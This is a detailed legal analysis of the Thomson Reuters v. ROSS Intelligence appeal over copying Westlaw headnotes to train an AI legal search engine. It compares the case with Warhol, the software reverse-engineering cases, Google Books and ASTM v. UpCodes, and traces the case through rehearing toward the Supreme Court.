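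A fair objection to Thomson Reuters' approach is that it counts competition twice, once under purpose and again under the fourth factor. A developer could lose both of the factors that usually matter most just because it has a rival product. The Supreme Court accepted some of that overlap in *Warhol* when it tied similarity of purpose to the risk of substitution, and ROSS itself called the two factors "closely related" in its brief. The overlap is a reason to be careful about how much total weight competition gets, but it doesn't make the training step a better measure of purpose.

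### How specific was *Warhol*?

The Supreme Court in *Warhol* ruled only on the 2016 licence that Goldsmith challenged, and expressly gave no opinion on whether Warhol had been entitled to make the portraits. So making a copy and later exploiting it can be separate uses with separate purposes, which helps ROSS.

According to ROSS's brief, Thomson Reuters wrote in the trial court that the infringement was the copying of Westlaw's content "as AI training material." If the training copies are the use that Thomson Reuters challenged, ROSS can argue that a court following *Warhol* should examine only those copies.

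This partly supports ROSS, but identifying the challenged use does not settle its purpose. The use in *Warhol* was a licence, and the Court judged its purpose by where the picture would appear, in a magazine about Prince, rather than treating licensing itself as the purpose. A court that took the same approach to ROSS's training copies would look to the search engine, because ROSS had no other plans for them. The comparison is imperfect, since the picture itself reached the magazine's readers while the headnotes stayed in the training data, but in both cases the immediate act made sense only because of what came after it.

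*Warhol* is less helpful to Thomson Reuters on how broadly to describe the product. The appeals court in that case had stressed that the photograph and the portraits were both works of visual art and, more narrowly, portraits of the same person. The Supreme Court described their shared purpose more narrowly still, as portraits of Prince for magazine stories about Prince. "Helping lawyers find law" is much broader, since it would also cover a treatise, a citation index or a librarian's help.

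Thomson Reuters probably also wins if the two purposes are described more specifically. A headnote states a point of law and leads the reader to a passage that supports it. ROSS's engine took a question about a point of law and led the reader to passages that answered it. These descriptions are about as specific as the comparison in *Warhol*, and the two purposes are still similar.

Even the training step differs less from Westlaw's use of headnotes than ROSS suggested. The "great" passages usually came from Westlaw's own links, so the program in the invented landlord example received the same pairing of a point of law with the passage about the March payment that a Westlaw user gets by clicking on the headnote. ROSS did use headnotes as data, but mostly to teach its program which passage supports which point of law, and Westlaw uses them to show its readers the same thing.

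ROSS could reply that the contractors found most of the passages in each memo themselves, and that the engineers computed features from all of those passages. It could also argue that a machine does not read, so the editor's expression never reached anyone. This non-expressive use argument does not depend on how broadly a court describes the purpose, and it is the part of ROSS's case that holds up best here.

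### Westlaw's own AI search

In her account of the facts, Montgomery-Reeves mentioned WestSearch Plus, the AI search function that Thomson Reuters trained on its headnotes and launched in 2018 as part of a new version of Westlaw. It bears on the dispute over purpose because Thomson Reuters had used the same headnotes to train a legal search model, which is how ROSS narrowly described its own purpose.

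But this argument can lead to the wrong result. A novelist writes a book for people to read, and that is still why the book exists if the publisher later trains a language model on it or licenses it to a company that does. Otherwise any owner could defeat a claim of transformative use by putting its work to the same new use, even years after somebody else thought of it. If ROSS's engine was the world's first AI legal search engine, as ROSS claimed, a later product from Westlaw doesn't make ROSS's idea less new.

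ROSS could cite WestSearch Plus to suggest that training on a headnote and reading it are separate uses, because Thomson Reuters had to do something extra with its headnotes to get an AI search function out of them. But this shows only that the headnotes have two uses, and Thomson Reuters was making both.

WestSearch Plus is better evidence about the products than about the original purpose of headnotes. It shows that Westlaw's owner regarded AI search as part of the same research service, and that a lawyer comparing ROSS with Westlaw after 2018 could find AI search in both. It also matters to the fourth factor, under which a court considers markets that an owner might enter. It supports Thomson Reuters on the first factor too, but the purposes can be compared adequately without it, because headnotes helped lawyers find cases for more than a century before anyone trained a model on them.

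### The concession at oral argument

At the June 2026 hearing, the judges turned immediately to the products and repeatedly asked ROSS's lawyer how its engine differed from Westlaw, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Asks How Legal Tech AI Tool Differed From Westlaw*. One judge complained that the lawyer was "dancing" around the question, Sterne Kessler reported.

ROSS's lawyer said that ROSS had written the memos, that it had used only 0.08 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, that the engine returned only quotations from public opinions, and that ROSS had trained it to "think like a lawyer". Most of this did not answer the question. Who wrote the memos and how many headnotes they drew on do not show what a customer could do with ROSS. Returning quotations is something the product does, but Westlaw's users can also read the opinions. Thinking like a lawyer might have been a real difference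 if ROSS's lawyer had explained what it let a customer do.

The lawyer also conceded that "at some level" ROSS's product and Westlaw were the same to a user. This concession was limited, since any two competing products are the same at some level, and the lawyer did not concede that training a model on headnotes has the same purpose as reading them. But ROSS had the burden of proving fair use, so it still needed to name a level at which the products differed and explain why the court should prefer that level. According to Sterne Kessler, the lawyer struggled to explain why the similarity did not defeat fair use.

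ROSS's brief contained a better answer. Westlaw gives lawyers an editor's summary of the opinion, while ROSS matched their questions directly to the judge's words. A court might still have found the purposes highly similar, but it would have had a concrete difference to consider. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Hammer Ross Over Westlaw Rivalry in AI Copyright Case* (2026) noted that Thomson Reuters' lawyer also faced critical questions.

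### The petition for rehearing and the Supreme Court

Within days of the ruling, ROSS said in a statement, "We intend to seek review by the Supreme Court" (PayAuthors, *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review*, 2026). It turned first to the full Third Circuit. The court's clerk gave ROSS until 3 November to ask for rehearing, and Thomson Reuters did not oppose the extra time (PayAuthors, *Third Circuit gives ROSS Intelligence until Nov. 3 to seek rehearing*, 2026).

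ROSS argued in the petition that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. A year and a half earlier, when it asked for permission to appeal in April 2025, ROSS had similarly complained that neither of Bibas's opinions had answered "the central question of factor one", as IPWatchdog's *ROSS Intelligence Appeals Originality, Fair Use Rulings* (2025) reported. Its opening brief suggests that the right question is whether turning headnotes into training data has a further purpose beyond that of the headnotes themselves. The panel asked instead whether ROSS's research platform had one.

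Even if the full court had agreed with ROSS that purpose should be judged by the training step, ROSS might still have lost. It would have had to show that teaching a program to match passages with points of law is very different from what a headnote does, and it would still have lacked a good reason for copying Westlaw in particular. But it would have had a real chance on the first factor, which it did not have once the panel compared the products.

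According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*, the Third Circuit denied the petition on 2 December 2026. Such denials are common because rehearing by the full court requires a majority of the active judges, who usually save it for conflicts with precedent or exceptionally important questions. Voting against rehearing does not commit a judge to the panel's reasoning.

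ROSS's lawyer, Yaira Dubin of Gibson Dunn, said that the ruling exposes AI developers to severe liability and confirmed that ROSS will ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. ROSS has 90 days from the denial to file, which gives it until early March 2027 unless a justice extends the deadline.

The Supreme Court hears only a small fraction of the appeals it receives, and two features of this case make review less likely. No other appeals court has ruled on AI training, so there is no disagreement between circuits to resolve. The case is also unfinished, with hundreds of headnotes and several other claims still undecided in Delaware, and the Court often prefers to wait for a final judgment. In ROSS's favour, the justices did not say in *Warhol* how to describe the purpose of copying done entirely while developing a product, and dozens of AI copyright cases are pending in the lower courts. If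 the Court declines, the panel's ruling stands and the remaining claims go back to Bibas.

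## Why did it not matter that users never saw a headnote?

ROSS meant its customers to see only passages from judicial opinions. Bibas wrote in 2023 that the company wanted a search engine that would "avoid human intermediated materials", such as an editor's commentary. Mark Davies, who argued the appeal for ROSS, emphasized this. In a summary he filed before the hearing, which ChatGPT Is Eating the World reproduces, he asked whether fair use protects ROSS's "internal use" of the headnotes.

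Intermediate copying is still copying, but it may be easier to excuse. ROSS based that argument largely on software cases in which courts had let companies copy a rival's program. The Third Circuit thought those cases were different because the programmers had needed to copy and ROSS had not needed to.

### The software cases

In the early 1990s a company called Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console, but it did not know what signals a game had to exchange with the console. It considered a licence from Sega but gave up because Sega would have become the exclusive manufacturer of all its games. Instead, its engineers bought a Genesis and three Sega games and copied the games' object code, the ones and zeros that a console runs and people can hardly read. They then used a program to turn the code back into something a programmer can follow, a process called disassembly. By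 comparing the three games, they worked out what the console required and wrote it up in a manual.

Accolade then wrote its own games from the manual. The only Sega code in them was a snippet of 20 to 25 bytes, which a later version of the console checked for before it would run a game. Each game was at least half a million bytes long.

In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the disassembly was fair use. The court recognised that Accolade wanted to make money from games that would compete with Sega's, but said that Accolade's direct purpose in copying was to study what the console required, and that any commercial exploitation of Sega's code was indirect. The case was a nearly ideal precedent for ROSS on how to describe purpose, because the court looked at the step where the copying happened and gave less weight to the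 final product.

However, the court considered disassembly fair on the condition that the copier had a legitimate reason to want the unprotected parts of a program and no other way to get at them. Copyright does not cover the signals that make a game run on a console. If Sega could have stopped rivals from making the copies they needed to find those signals, it would in practice have owned the signals without meeting the much stricter requirements for a patent.

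The Ninth Circuit considered the subject again in *Sony v. Connectix* (2000). Connectix sold the Virtual Game Station, a program that let people play PlayStation games on a Macintosh. To make it, the engineers copied the PlayStation's BIOS, the built-in software that starts the console and handles its basic operations. They ran the copy repeatedly on their own computers to see what it did, disassembled parts of it, and wrote a replacement. The finished program contained none of Sony's code.

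Connectix also won, but the court reasoned differently about its purpose. The court called the Virtual Game Station "modestly transformative" because it let people play the games on a computer, in places where they had no console. The court was judging the finished product, which competed directly with Sony's.

In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), Google shipped the copied material in its final product, so the copying was not intermediate. Android, Google's smartphone system, included about 11,500 lines of "declaring code" from the Java programming platform. Each line names a ready-made task, and typing that name in a program calls the code that performs the task. Google wrote its own code for the tasks but kept the names, which Java programmers already knew. The Supreme Court held that Google's purpose was to let those programmers use their skills on a new platform, and that Google took only what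 it needed for that purpose.

| Case | Copied material in the finished product | Could the copier have done without it? | Did the product compete with the owner's? | Fair use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sega v. Accolade* | A snippet of 20 to 25 bytes | No | Yes, as one game among many | Yes |
| *Sony v. Connectix* | None | No | Yes, directly | Yes |
| *Google v. Oracle* | About 11,500 lines | Yes, but programmers would have had to learn new commands | Hardly; the Supreme Court saw two different markets | Yes |
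| *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* | None | Yes | Yes, directly | No |

The clearest difference between ROSS and the two Ninth Circuit defendants is that ROSS had another way to build its product. Whether the copied material reached users does not explain the different results, because Google won although Android shipped with the lines it had copied, while ROSS lost after giving its customers nothing it had copied. Competition does not explain them either, because Connectix competed with the PlayStation as openly as ROSS did with Westlaw.

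### Necessity and ease

According to Brinsa, the Third Circuit distinguished the software cases because the programmers in them had to copy to reach functional elements that copyright does not protect and to make programs work together. ROSS had free judicial opinions to work from, so the court wrote, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

This implies that a company that copies in private still needs a reason beyond saving itself work. That does not make every convenient copy unfair. Under *Warhol*, a copier whose purpose is plainly different may win the first factor without showing much need, but ROSS's purpose was not plainly different.

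Headnotes are in plain English, so ROSS's contractors could have reworded them, which would have been easier than going back to the opinions. Accolade's engineers had to copy Sega's games to read them, but anyone with access to Westlaw can read a headnote and put its point of law in other words. In the invented landlord example, a contractor could have asked, "If a tenant breaks the lease and the landlord goes on taking rent, is it too late to evict?" That question covers the same point as the headnote without reusing its sentence. Doing this thousands of times might still have broken Westlaw's terms of use, and Thomson Reuters might have objected that the contractors were borrowing its editors' selection of points. But the appeal concerns 2,243 headnotes whose wording the contractors followed closely without needing to.

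ROSS described the headnotes as interchangeable, which made it harder to argue that copying them was necessary. According to the Third Circuit's hearing transcript, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2026), Davies said on ROSS's behalf that "any 0.08%" of Westlaw's headnotes would have done. If so, ROSS did not need any particular headnote. Davies did not really try to show need, and argued instead that the law does not require ROSS to show it.

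### Judge Bove's questions

The software cases came up at the hearing mostly because Judge Bove raised them. He asked Dale Cendali, who represented Thomson Reuters, to address all three.

Cendali said that the two Ninth Circuit decisions helped her side. The judges in *Sega* had held that copying done while making a product can infringe even if the finished product does not, and had then excused Accolade because it needed the copies to make its games compatible. ROSS had no compatibility problem to solve. She is right about the structure of *Sega*, which is easy to miss when a lawyer cites the case only to show that intermediate copying is fair.

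Bove then suggested a comparison more favourable to ROSS. A line of declaring code directs a programmer to the code that performs the task, and a headnote, once clicked, directs a lawyer to a passage of the opinion that "is public and is everybody's". If headnotes mainly direct lawyers to the opinion, they look more like the functional material that Google was allowed to copy.

Cendali answered that declaring code is about as functional as code can be, while people write headnotes after analysing the law. She added that the Supreme Court had cared about programmers who already knew the Java commands. Her second answer is better, because Google had to keep the exact names so that programmers could use the commands they had learned. No lawyer had to know a headnote's wording to use ROSS, so the contractors could have changed every word without making the product harder to use.

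In his rebuttal, Davies said there was "no strict necessity requirement" and that a legitimate purpose was enough. Bove pointed out that *Sega* involved object code, which people cannot read, whereas "Ross employees could read the opinions". Davies replied that "the opinions are not the work".

His reply has some merit, because the court in *Sega* asked whether Accolade had another way to get at the unprotected parts of the work it copied, and the works ROSS copied were headnotes. But the unprotected part of a headnote is the point of law, which the contractor can get from either the headnote or the opinion. Davies had already agreed, when Judge Montgomery-Reeves asked him, that ROSS could have written its questions from the same opinions.

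Davies also quoted a line from *Sega* about a copier who "has a legitimate reason" for wanting to understand a program. He said ROSS's reason was that, like other start-ups, it was "under huge time pressure". Bove replied, "That sounds very commercial." The quotation did not help ROSS much, because the Ninth Circuit's sentence also requires that the copier have no other means of access.

Bove told Davies that he did not think ROSS's use of headnotes resembled what the programmers had done. The panel's opinion, which he joined, follows the same reasoning.

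### How Bibas changed his mind

In 2023 Bibas had been much more open to ROSS's comparison. He treated *Sega* and *Connectix* as relevant to AI training, and he declined to read too much into *Warhol*, which was then four months old. He thought the two software cases helped ROSS if its program had only learned patterns of language from the headnotes, but not if it had reproduced the editors' drafting. He left that disputed question to a jury.

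It's not obvious how a jury would have answered that question. ROSS's engine ranked passages and wrote nothing, so it could not reproduce an editor's drafting in the ordinary sense. It may have picked up some of the editors' judgment about which passage supports which point of law, since many of the "great" answers came from Westlaw's links. But that judgment is also a pattern that a program can learn, and it's not clear whether Bibas's test would treat picking it up as learning a pattern or as reproducing the editors' drafting.

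In his 2025 opinion, Bibas changed his mind and decided the question without a jury. He set *Sega* and *Connectix* aside because they were about copying computer code and depended partly on the need to copy in order to reach the ideas underneath. Headnotes are not code, and ROSS did not need to copy them to reach their ideas. He therefore turned to *Warhol* and compared the broad purposes of the two products.

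The point about code has some support in *Google v. Oracle*, where the Supreme Court observed that programs differ from books and films because they almost always serve a function. But it is a weak reason on its own. Suppose a company can get the measurements in a rival's digital maps only by copying the map files. The measurements are facts, which nobody owns, and the files are as unreadable to people as a Sega game was. A judge who confined the software cases to programs could not apply them here, even though the reason for allowing the copying would be the same.

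The Third Circuit adopted Bibas's reasoning about need. It also mentioned functional elements and programs working together, but nothing in Brinsa's account suggests that the court limited the software cases to code. If that is right, the company with the map files could still cite those cases in the Third Circuit and argue that it had no other way to reach the facts.

According to Justia's *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit* (2026), the panel found a "minimal transformative purpose". The Ninth Circuit used similar words when it called Connectix's product "modestly transformative" and ruled for Connectix. But Connectix could also show that it had needed to copy, and its case came 23 years before *Warhol* made judges more sceptical of small differences.

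### How much need is enough?

Davies was right that courts do not require strict necessity. *Warhol*'s standard is reasonable necessity, and a Third Circuit panel cannot raise a standard that the Supreme Court has set.

*Connectix* also allows some copying for convenience. Sony argued that the engineers had made more copies of its BIOS than necessary, because they could have disassembled the whole program at the start instead of repeatedly running it on their computers. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument, saying that the method of copying had to be necessary, not each copy, and that it did not want to force engineers to work in the least efficient way. ROSS could argue that it also chose the more efficient method, but one of its options involved copying nothing that Thomson Reuters owned, whereas both of Connectix's involved copying Sony's program.

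Reasonable necessity is therefore probably the right standard, and ROSS would have failed it. The concession to Montgomery-Reeves about the opinions is hard to overcome, and the only obstacles Davies described were time and money. A company building the same engine today would have even less excuse, because a language model could draft the questions from public judicial opinions at very little cost.

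Matthew Sag raised a more serious problem with relying on need when he criticised Bibas's 2025 ruling. He wrote that "other smartphones ran without making life easy for Java programmers." Google could have written its own commands, but it copied Java's because programmers would find the familiar ones easier. If ease never justifies copying, *Google v. Oracle* looks hard to explain.

The reply depends on whose effort the copying saved. Google's copying let outside programmers keep using skills they had spent years acquiring, and the Supreme Court worried that Oracle would otherwise control what those programmers could create in the future. ROSS's copying saved its own contractors some drafting. Google also could not have used what programmers already knew if it had written new commands, but ROSS could have achieved its aim with newly written questions.

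This answer is good but incomplete, because it accepts the Supreme Court's description of what Google was trying to do. If Google's aim was just to build a smartphone, it did not need Java's commands. ROSS could likewise say that its aim was to build an AI search engine before its money ran out, which would make the headnotes look more necessary. What a copier needed therefore depends on how its purpose is described. A court can limit this problem by refusing to count the copier's budget and deadlines as part of the purpose. Bove seemed inclined to do that when he called time pressure commercial.

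Sag also complained that Bibas had not explained how ROSS differed from companies whose non-expressive uses courts had found fair, such as the makers of plagiarism detectors. On this view, it does not matter whether ROSS needed to copy the headnotes, because the editors' expression never reaches a reader.

The panel's emphasis on need does distinguish ROSS from the maker of a plagiarism detector. A detector cannot catch a student copying from an essay it doesn't hold, so its maker has no substitute for the essays, whereas ROSS had a substitute for what it copied. The non-expressive theory also goes further than the software cases did. If it were enough that no reader receives the copied expression, the Ninth Circuit would have had no reason in *Sega* to ask whether Accolade had another way to learn what the console required. Still, the theory is clearer than a test of need, since a developer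 can tell in advance whether its product will display anyone's text but may have to wait for a judge to decide whether its copying was necessary.

### When there is no free substitute

The question of need was easy for the Third Circuit because anyone may copy judicial opinions. Many developers have no comparable free material. Someone building a translation program for a small language, for example, may find that every book in that language is still in copyright. The developer has to copy some of them, but each publisher can truthfully say that the program would have worked without its books. Accolade did not face this problem because it had to study Sega's games to learn what Sega's console required.

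A court that considered each book separately would find that the translation developer did not need any particular one, even though the program could not exist without books. It would make more sense to ask whether the developer needed works of that kind. *Warhol* complicates this, because copying is easiest to justify when the copier needs a particular work, as a parodist does. The developer would still have a better argument than ROSS about the purpose of its copying, because people do not use a translation program as a substitute for a novel.

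The publishers would also argue that the developer could buy a licence. Accolade and Google had both looked into licences and then copied without one, and neither court treated that as proof that the copying was unnecessary. But both companies wanted functional material, and in Accolade's case copyright did not protect it. A developer that wants sentences because they are well written wants something copyright does protect, so a judge may reasonably expect it to pay, as the Second Circuit expected Texaco to.

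The choice between strict and reasonable necessity would matter most to a company that wants facts from a very large number of readable entries. A start-up might, for example, copy a publisher's entries on the side effects of 100,000 drug combinations so that a program can extract the side effects. Anyone is free to use those facts. Staff could in theory read every entry and write down the facts by hand, so the copying would not be strictly necessary. But if that would take decades, a judge applying *Warhol*'s standard could well find the copying reasonably necessary. The start-up would then have the justification that ROSS lacked, though if it sold the results to doctors who bought the publisher's guide, it would still have to explain how its purpose was different.

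## Why did Google Books and UpCodes not save ROSS's defence?

ROSS also relied on cases that seem closer to its product than the games console cases. Between 2009 and 2015, federal appeals courts let Google, a group of universities and a plagiarism checker copy whole works to build tools that search or compare text. In April 2026, the Third Circuit refused to stop a start-up from publishing copyrighted building standards that had become law. ROSS argued that this decision, *ASTM v. UpCodes*, required the court to reverse Bibas.

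The panel's main reasons suggest a distinction between ROSS and the defendants in *Google Books* and *UpCodes*. Those defendants won largely because their tools served a different purpose from the works they had copied, while the panel thought ROSS's purpose was highly similar to Westlaw's. Drawing this distinction takes some inference, because Montgomery-Reeves mentioned neither case in the introduction to her opinion, where she gave those reasons.

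### Tools built from whole works

In *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), four high-school students sued the company behind the plagiarism checker Turnitin for keeping copies of their essays. One possible harm was that nobody would buy an essay to hand in once Turnitin could recognise it. The Fourth Circuit accepted that the archive might reduce demand for the essays, but said it did not replace them. The company's use had nothing to do with what the students expressed.

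*Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014) concerned a digital library that several universities had made by scanning more than ten million books. A search for a word showed which books contained it, on which pages and how often, but showed none of the text unless the book was out of copyright or the copyright holder had agreed. The Second Circuit called this kind of search "quintessentially transformative".

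A year later, in *Authors Guild v. Google*, the same court considered a tool that showed some text. Google had scanned more than 20 million books and displayed up to three snippets from a book for each search, each about an eighth of a page. It permanently blocked parts of every book, and it showed no snippets from dictionaries or cookbooks, because a single snippet might be all the reader wanted. Pierre Leval, whose article had introduced the word "transformative", wrote the opinion. He held that an author's rights do not include control over information about a book, such as whether a certain word appears in it. Google's profit motive did not change the result.

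The Second Circuit did rule against a search service in *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018). TVEyes recorded television broadcasts and let subscribers search them and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The judges found the service somewhat transformative, but the clips gave subscribers too much of what Fox sold. ROSS, by contrast, gave its customers none of Westlaw's text.

These decisions do not bind the Third Circuit, but they are still persuasive authority. The Supreme Court quoted Leval's Google opinion with approval in *Warhol*, so a lawyer cannot dismiss it as a product of the period when judges found transformative use too easily.

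### The theory of non-expressive use

Legal scholars drew the theory of non-expressive use largely from these cases. Authors normally lose sales when someone else delivers their expression to the public, but under this theory, a computer that only extracts facts or patterns from a work does not take what copyright was meant to protect. The results of the three cases that favoured the copiers fit the theory, although the judges did not state a rule in those terms.

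ROSS's use fits the theory too. ROSS even had a stronger claim than Google, which displayed some of the text it had copied.

In 2025, Matthew Sag accused Bibas of neglecting "seemingly comparable precedents", including those on library digitisation and plagiarism detection. Bibas had used the Google case, both to weigh the factors and to favour ROSS on the third. But Sag's complaint is fair on the first factor, because a judge who accepts that searching books is a new purpose should explain why searching opinions with a program trained on headnotes is not.

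The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025) filed a brief supporting ROSS on appeal, joined by two library associations, the advocacy group Public Knowledge, the Internet Archive and Public.Resource.Org. The last two had been defendants in fair use cases that the Third Circuit would discuss in *UpCodes*. Public.Resource.Org had won its case and the Internet Archive had lost.

### Where the search leads

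A reader who searches Google Books for "harpoon" learns which of the books Google copied mention harpoons, and may then buy or borrow one of those books. Thomson Reuters emphasised this in its main appeal brief, in a passage quoted in Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*. It said that the snippets were unlikely to replace the books and that Google's tool "actually helped customers find the original books".

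ROSS led lawyers to opinions without showing them that the headnotes existed. A tool closer to Google Books would show lawyers which Westlaw headnotes mention a particular statute and send them to Westlaw to read them. That tool would supply information about the headnotes, and might even bring Thomson Reuters customers.

The copied works also had different original uses. People read novels and histories for their contents, so turning them into a search index puts them to a use their authors never intended. The same is true of the essays in Turnitin's archive. A headnote, however, is already a finding aid, and ROSS used it to build another one. This is probably the best answer to Sag, and it follows from the panel's comparison of purposes.

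On the Third Circuit's reasoning, the publisher of a concordance would have a better claim against Google than a novelist would. A concordance lists every place where an author uses a given word, and a search engine over the author's works does the same job faster. If Google scanned a library's copy, the publisher could argue, as Thomson Reuters did, that the copied work and the new tool help people find the same things. The Second Circuit did not have to answer that argument, because the individual authors who sued Google had written ordinary books. Google could reply that its search also tells people the concordance exists.

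At the June 2026 hearing, Cendali argued for Thomson Reuters that Bibas had misapplied the Google decision when he credited ROSS for not displaying the headnotes. According to the Third Circuit's *Transcript from the audio recording of the oral argument* (2026), she said visibility mattered to the Second Circuit because the question was whether people would read snippets instead of books. She thought visibility was irrelevant to ROSS, whose whole platform was "built on Westlaw".

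Her account of the Google case is largely right. The Second Circuit cared about how much text Google displayed because displayed text might replace a book. Westlaw stood to lose customers because a rival could answer the same legal questions, not because people could read its headnotes elsewhere.

Supporters of non-expressive use would reply that copyright does not protect Westlaw from that kind of loss, since ROSS's answers contained none of the Westlaw editors' expression. The search-tool cases do not settle the point, because Google was not selling its own novels, the universities were not competing with the authors whose books they had scanned, and Turnitin did not write essays. The judges in those cases therefore did not have to decide, as the Third Circuit did, whether a non-expressive use stays fair when the finished product competes directly with the copied work.

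Like the panel, Judge Alsup treated this difference as important. He ruled in favour of AI training in *Bartz v. Anthropic* but agreed with Bibas about ROSS. Thomson Reuters' *Appellee's Briefing Regarding American Society for Testing and Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) quotes him as saying that ROSS had used a proprietary system for finding opinions to create "a competing AI tool for finding court opinions".

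### The building standards in *UpCodes*

ASTM International is a non-profit organisation that writes technical standards, such as specifications for steel pipes. Committees vote on each standard, outside experts review it, and ASTM reconsiders it every five years. ASTM earns about 70 per cent of its revenue from selling standards.

Legislatures often make these standards part of the law without reprinting them, a practice called incorporation by reference. Philadelphia, for example, adopted the 2018 edition of the International Building Code, a model code written by a private body. That code requires steel pipe piles to meet the ASTM A252 standard. A Philadelphia builder who uses these piles must therefore follow a standard whose text isn't in the city's own code.

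UpCodes, a for-profit start-up, runs a searchable online library of building codes. In April 2024 it added ten ASTM standards on steel and aluminium, in full and unaltered, without a licence. Anyone with a free account can read and copy them, and paying subscribers get extra tools, such as annotation. ASTM sued and asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have made UpCodes take the standards down while the case went on. The trial judge, Anita Brody, refused in October 2024, and the Third Circuit affirmed her decision on 7 April 2026. Judge Restrepo, who wrote the Third Circuit's opinion, later sat on the three-judge ROSS panel.

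### How identical text served a different purpose

As Restrepo explained in *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc.* (2026), ASTM publishes its standards to tell industry about current best practice, while UpCodes publishes them to tell people what the law is.

The way UpCodes published the standards supported this distinction. By the time of the appeal, ASTM had updated nine of the ten standards, but UpCodes still showed the old versions because the building code had adopted those. It also displayed each standard under the code of a particular place, included any local amendments, and left out standards that no law had adopted. An inspector checking whether a building complied with Philadelphia law needed the old version, though it would have served an engineer looking for the latest advice on steel badly.

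ASTM argued that a company could not transform a work by republishing it word for word. Restrepo answered that the first factor concerns purpose, not just a difference in expression. He cited *iParadigms*, among other cases, to show that a use can be transformative even if the work is unaltered. He contrasted *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), in which the Second Circuit ruled against the Internet Archive for lending scanned books. The Archive had changed the format, but people still used its copies to read the books.

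UpCodes also had a good reason to copy, because it could not tell people what the law required without copying the text that the law had adopted. That text included passages ASTM labelled non-mandatory. Standard A252, for example, lets the wall of a pipe be up to 12.5 per cent thinner than its nominal thickness, but a reader who wanted to comply would also need the table of minimum thicknesses, which is in an appendix with that label.

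The two organisations shared some users, since builders and engineers go to both for help with compliance. Restrepo said that the Third Circuit had never held that "some overlap in audience or general aim" was necessarily fatal. UpCodes' commercial status made little difference, because its customers paid for software and could read the standards for free.

### What ASTM did not prove

The Third Circuit did not finally decide that UpCodes' copying was fair. ASTM had to show a reasonable probability of winning to get an injunction, and the appeal judges reviewed Brody's findings of fact with deference. The U.S. Copyright Office's *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) describes the court as holding that she had not abused her discretion. ASTM could still win with better evidence later in the case.

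Much of the missing evidence concerned ASTM's revenue. ASTM showed that some of its subscribers had looked at the standards on UpCodes, but not how many then cancelled their subscriptions. It did not say how much of its revenue came from standards that had become law. Sales of the individual standards fell sharply once ASTM updated them, which suggested that few people would pay for old versions anyway.

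Restrepo treated the fourth factor as equivocal, although UpCodes had the burden of proving fair use and uncertainty would normally count against it. He did not presume significant harm, because he had already found the use transformative, and the other three factors favoured UpCodes.

ASTM sells a package of more than 2,300 standards that building codes refer to. If the package contained the outdated versions and arranged them by code, ASTM too would be selling people the law as it stood, and its purpose would be much closer to UpCodes's. The record did not show whether the package did this, so Restrepo left the question open.

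### ROSS's argument that *UpCodes* required reversal

Soon after *UpCodes* was decided, ROSS sent the Third Circuit a letter about it. Cendali (2026), in *Response to ROSS's Fed. R. App. P.28(j) Letter*, replied on 16 April that the case supported Thomson Reuters. On 27 April, the court gave each side 14 days to file a brief on the decision. LawNext's *Each Side Claims the Same Recent Ruling Supports Its Position* (2026) reported that ROSS treated *UpCodes* as essentially controlling.

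ROSS Intelligence's *Supplemental Brief for Defendant-Appellant* (2026) called the facts of the UpCodes case and its own "nearly identical". In both, a start-up had built a research platform by copying legal material without a licence. ROSS pointed to one difference in its favour: UpCodes had published the works it copied in full, while ROSS had published none of the material it copied. ROSS therefore argued that if the court excused UpCodes, it should excuse ROSS too.

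The brief also accused Bibas of looking at ROSS's motives, because he had written that ROSS took the headnotes to make it easier to develop a competing tool. Restrepo had said in *UpCodes* that the test was objective and depended on what the copier "does with the original work". ROSS argued that it had used the headnotes to train a model.

That phrase gives ROSS some support, but the facts of *UpCodes* did not test it. UpCodes put the standards straight into its product, with no training step, so Restrepo did not have to choose between what the company did with the works and what its product was for. The objection about motives is weaker, because a judge can tell from ROSS's search engine, prices and advertisements that it was competing with Westlaw, without knowing anyone's motives.

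ROSS also argued that it had changed the medium by turning text into data, and that this made its use more transformative than UpCodes' unaltered copies. But when Restrepo discussed the Internet Archive, he said that digitising a book was not enough without a new purpose, which counts against ROSS's argument.

Finally, ROSS argued under the first factor that teaching a machine the language of law was a compelling reason to copy. This does not explain why the machine had to learn from Westlaw's headnotes. UpCodes had to copy A252 to publish Philadelphia's requirements for steel piles, but ROSS could have written its own questions.

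UpCodes gave away the copied standards and charged for separate software. ROSS's customers paid for a search engine whose ranking model had learned from the copied headnotes, so the copying contributed directly to what ROSS sold. This makes the parties' disagreement about whether ROSS offered anything for free less important than it seems. Thomson Reuters said ROSS had no free option, while ROSS pointed to a free browser extension, a two-week trial and some users with free access to the whole platform.

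Davies opened his argument in June by saying that *UpCodes* required the judges to reverse. Judge Restrepo soon interrupted him to ask about market harm. The Third Circuit's transcript shows that none of the three judges asked either lawyer about *UpCodes*, though both lawyers continued to cite it.

### The two cases side by side

| | *UpCodes* | *ROSS* |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status of the copied text | Standards that Philadelphia and other places had made law | Editors' summaries with no legal force |
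| Who saw the copied text | Anyone with a free account | No customer |
| Purpose of the original | To set out current best practice | To help researchers find and understand the law |
| Purpose of the new product | To show what building law requires | To help researchers find the law |
| Need to copy | Yes, to publish the law in full | No, because the contractors could have used the opinions |
| Competition | Some shared users; unclear how far the products overlapped | Direct, as ROSS admitted |
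| Proof of harm | Thin, on an early record | Some customers had switched, on a record made after discovery |
| Stage | Preliminary injunction refused | Summary judgment for the copyright owner |

The difference in legal status is the easiest to defend, because a builder can break the law by ignoring A252, while headnotes are not law. ROSS tried to minimize this difference by calling the headnotes "legal standards" and describing them as sentences taken from public opinions, but that description does not fit the 2,243 headnotes in the appeal.

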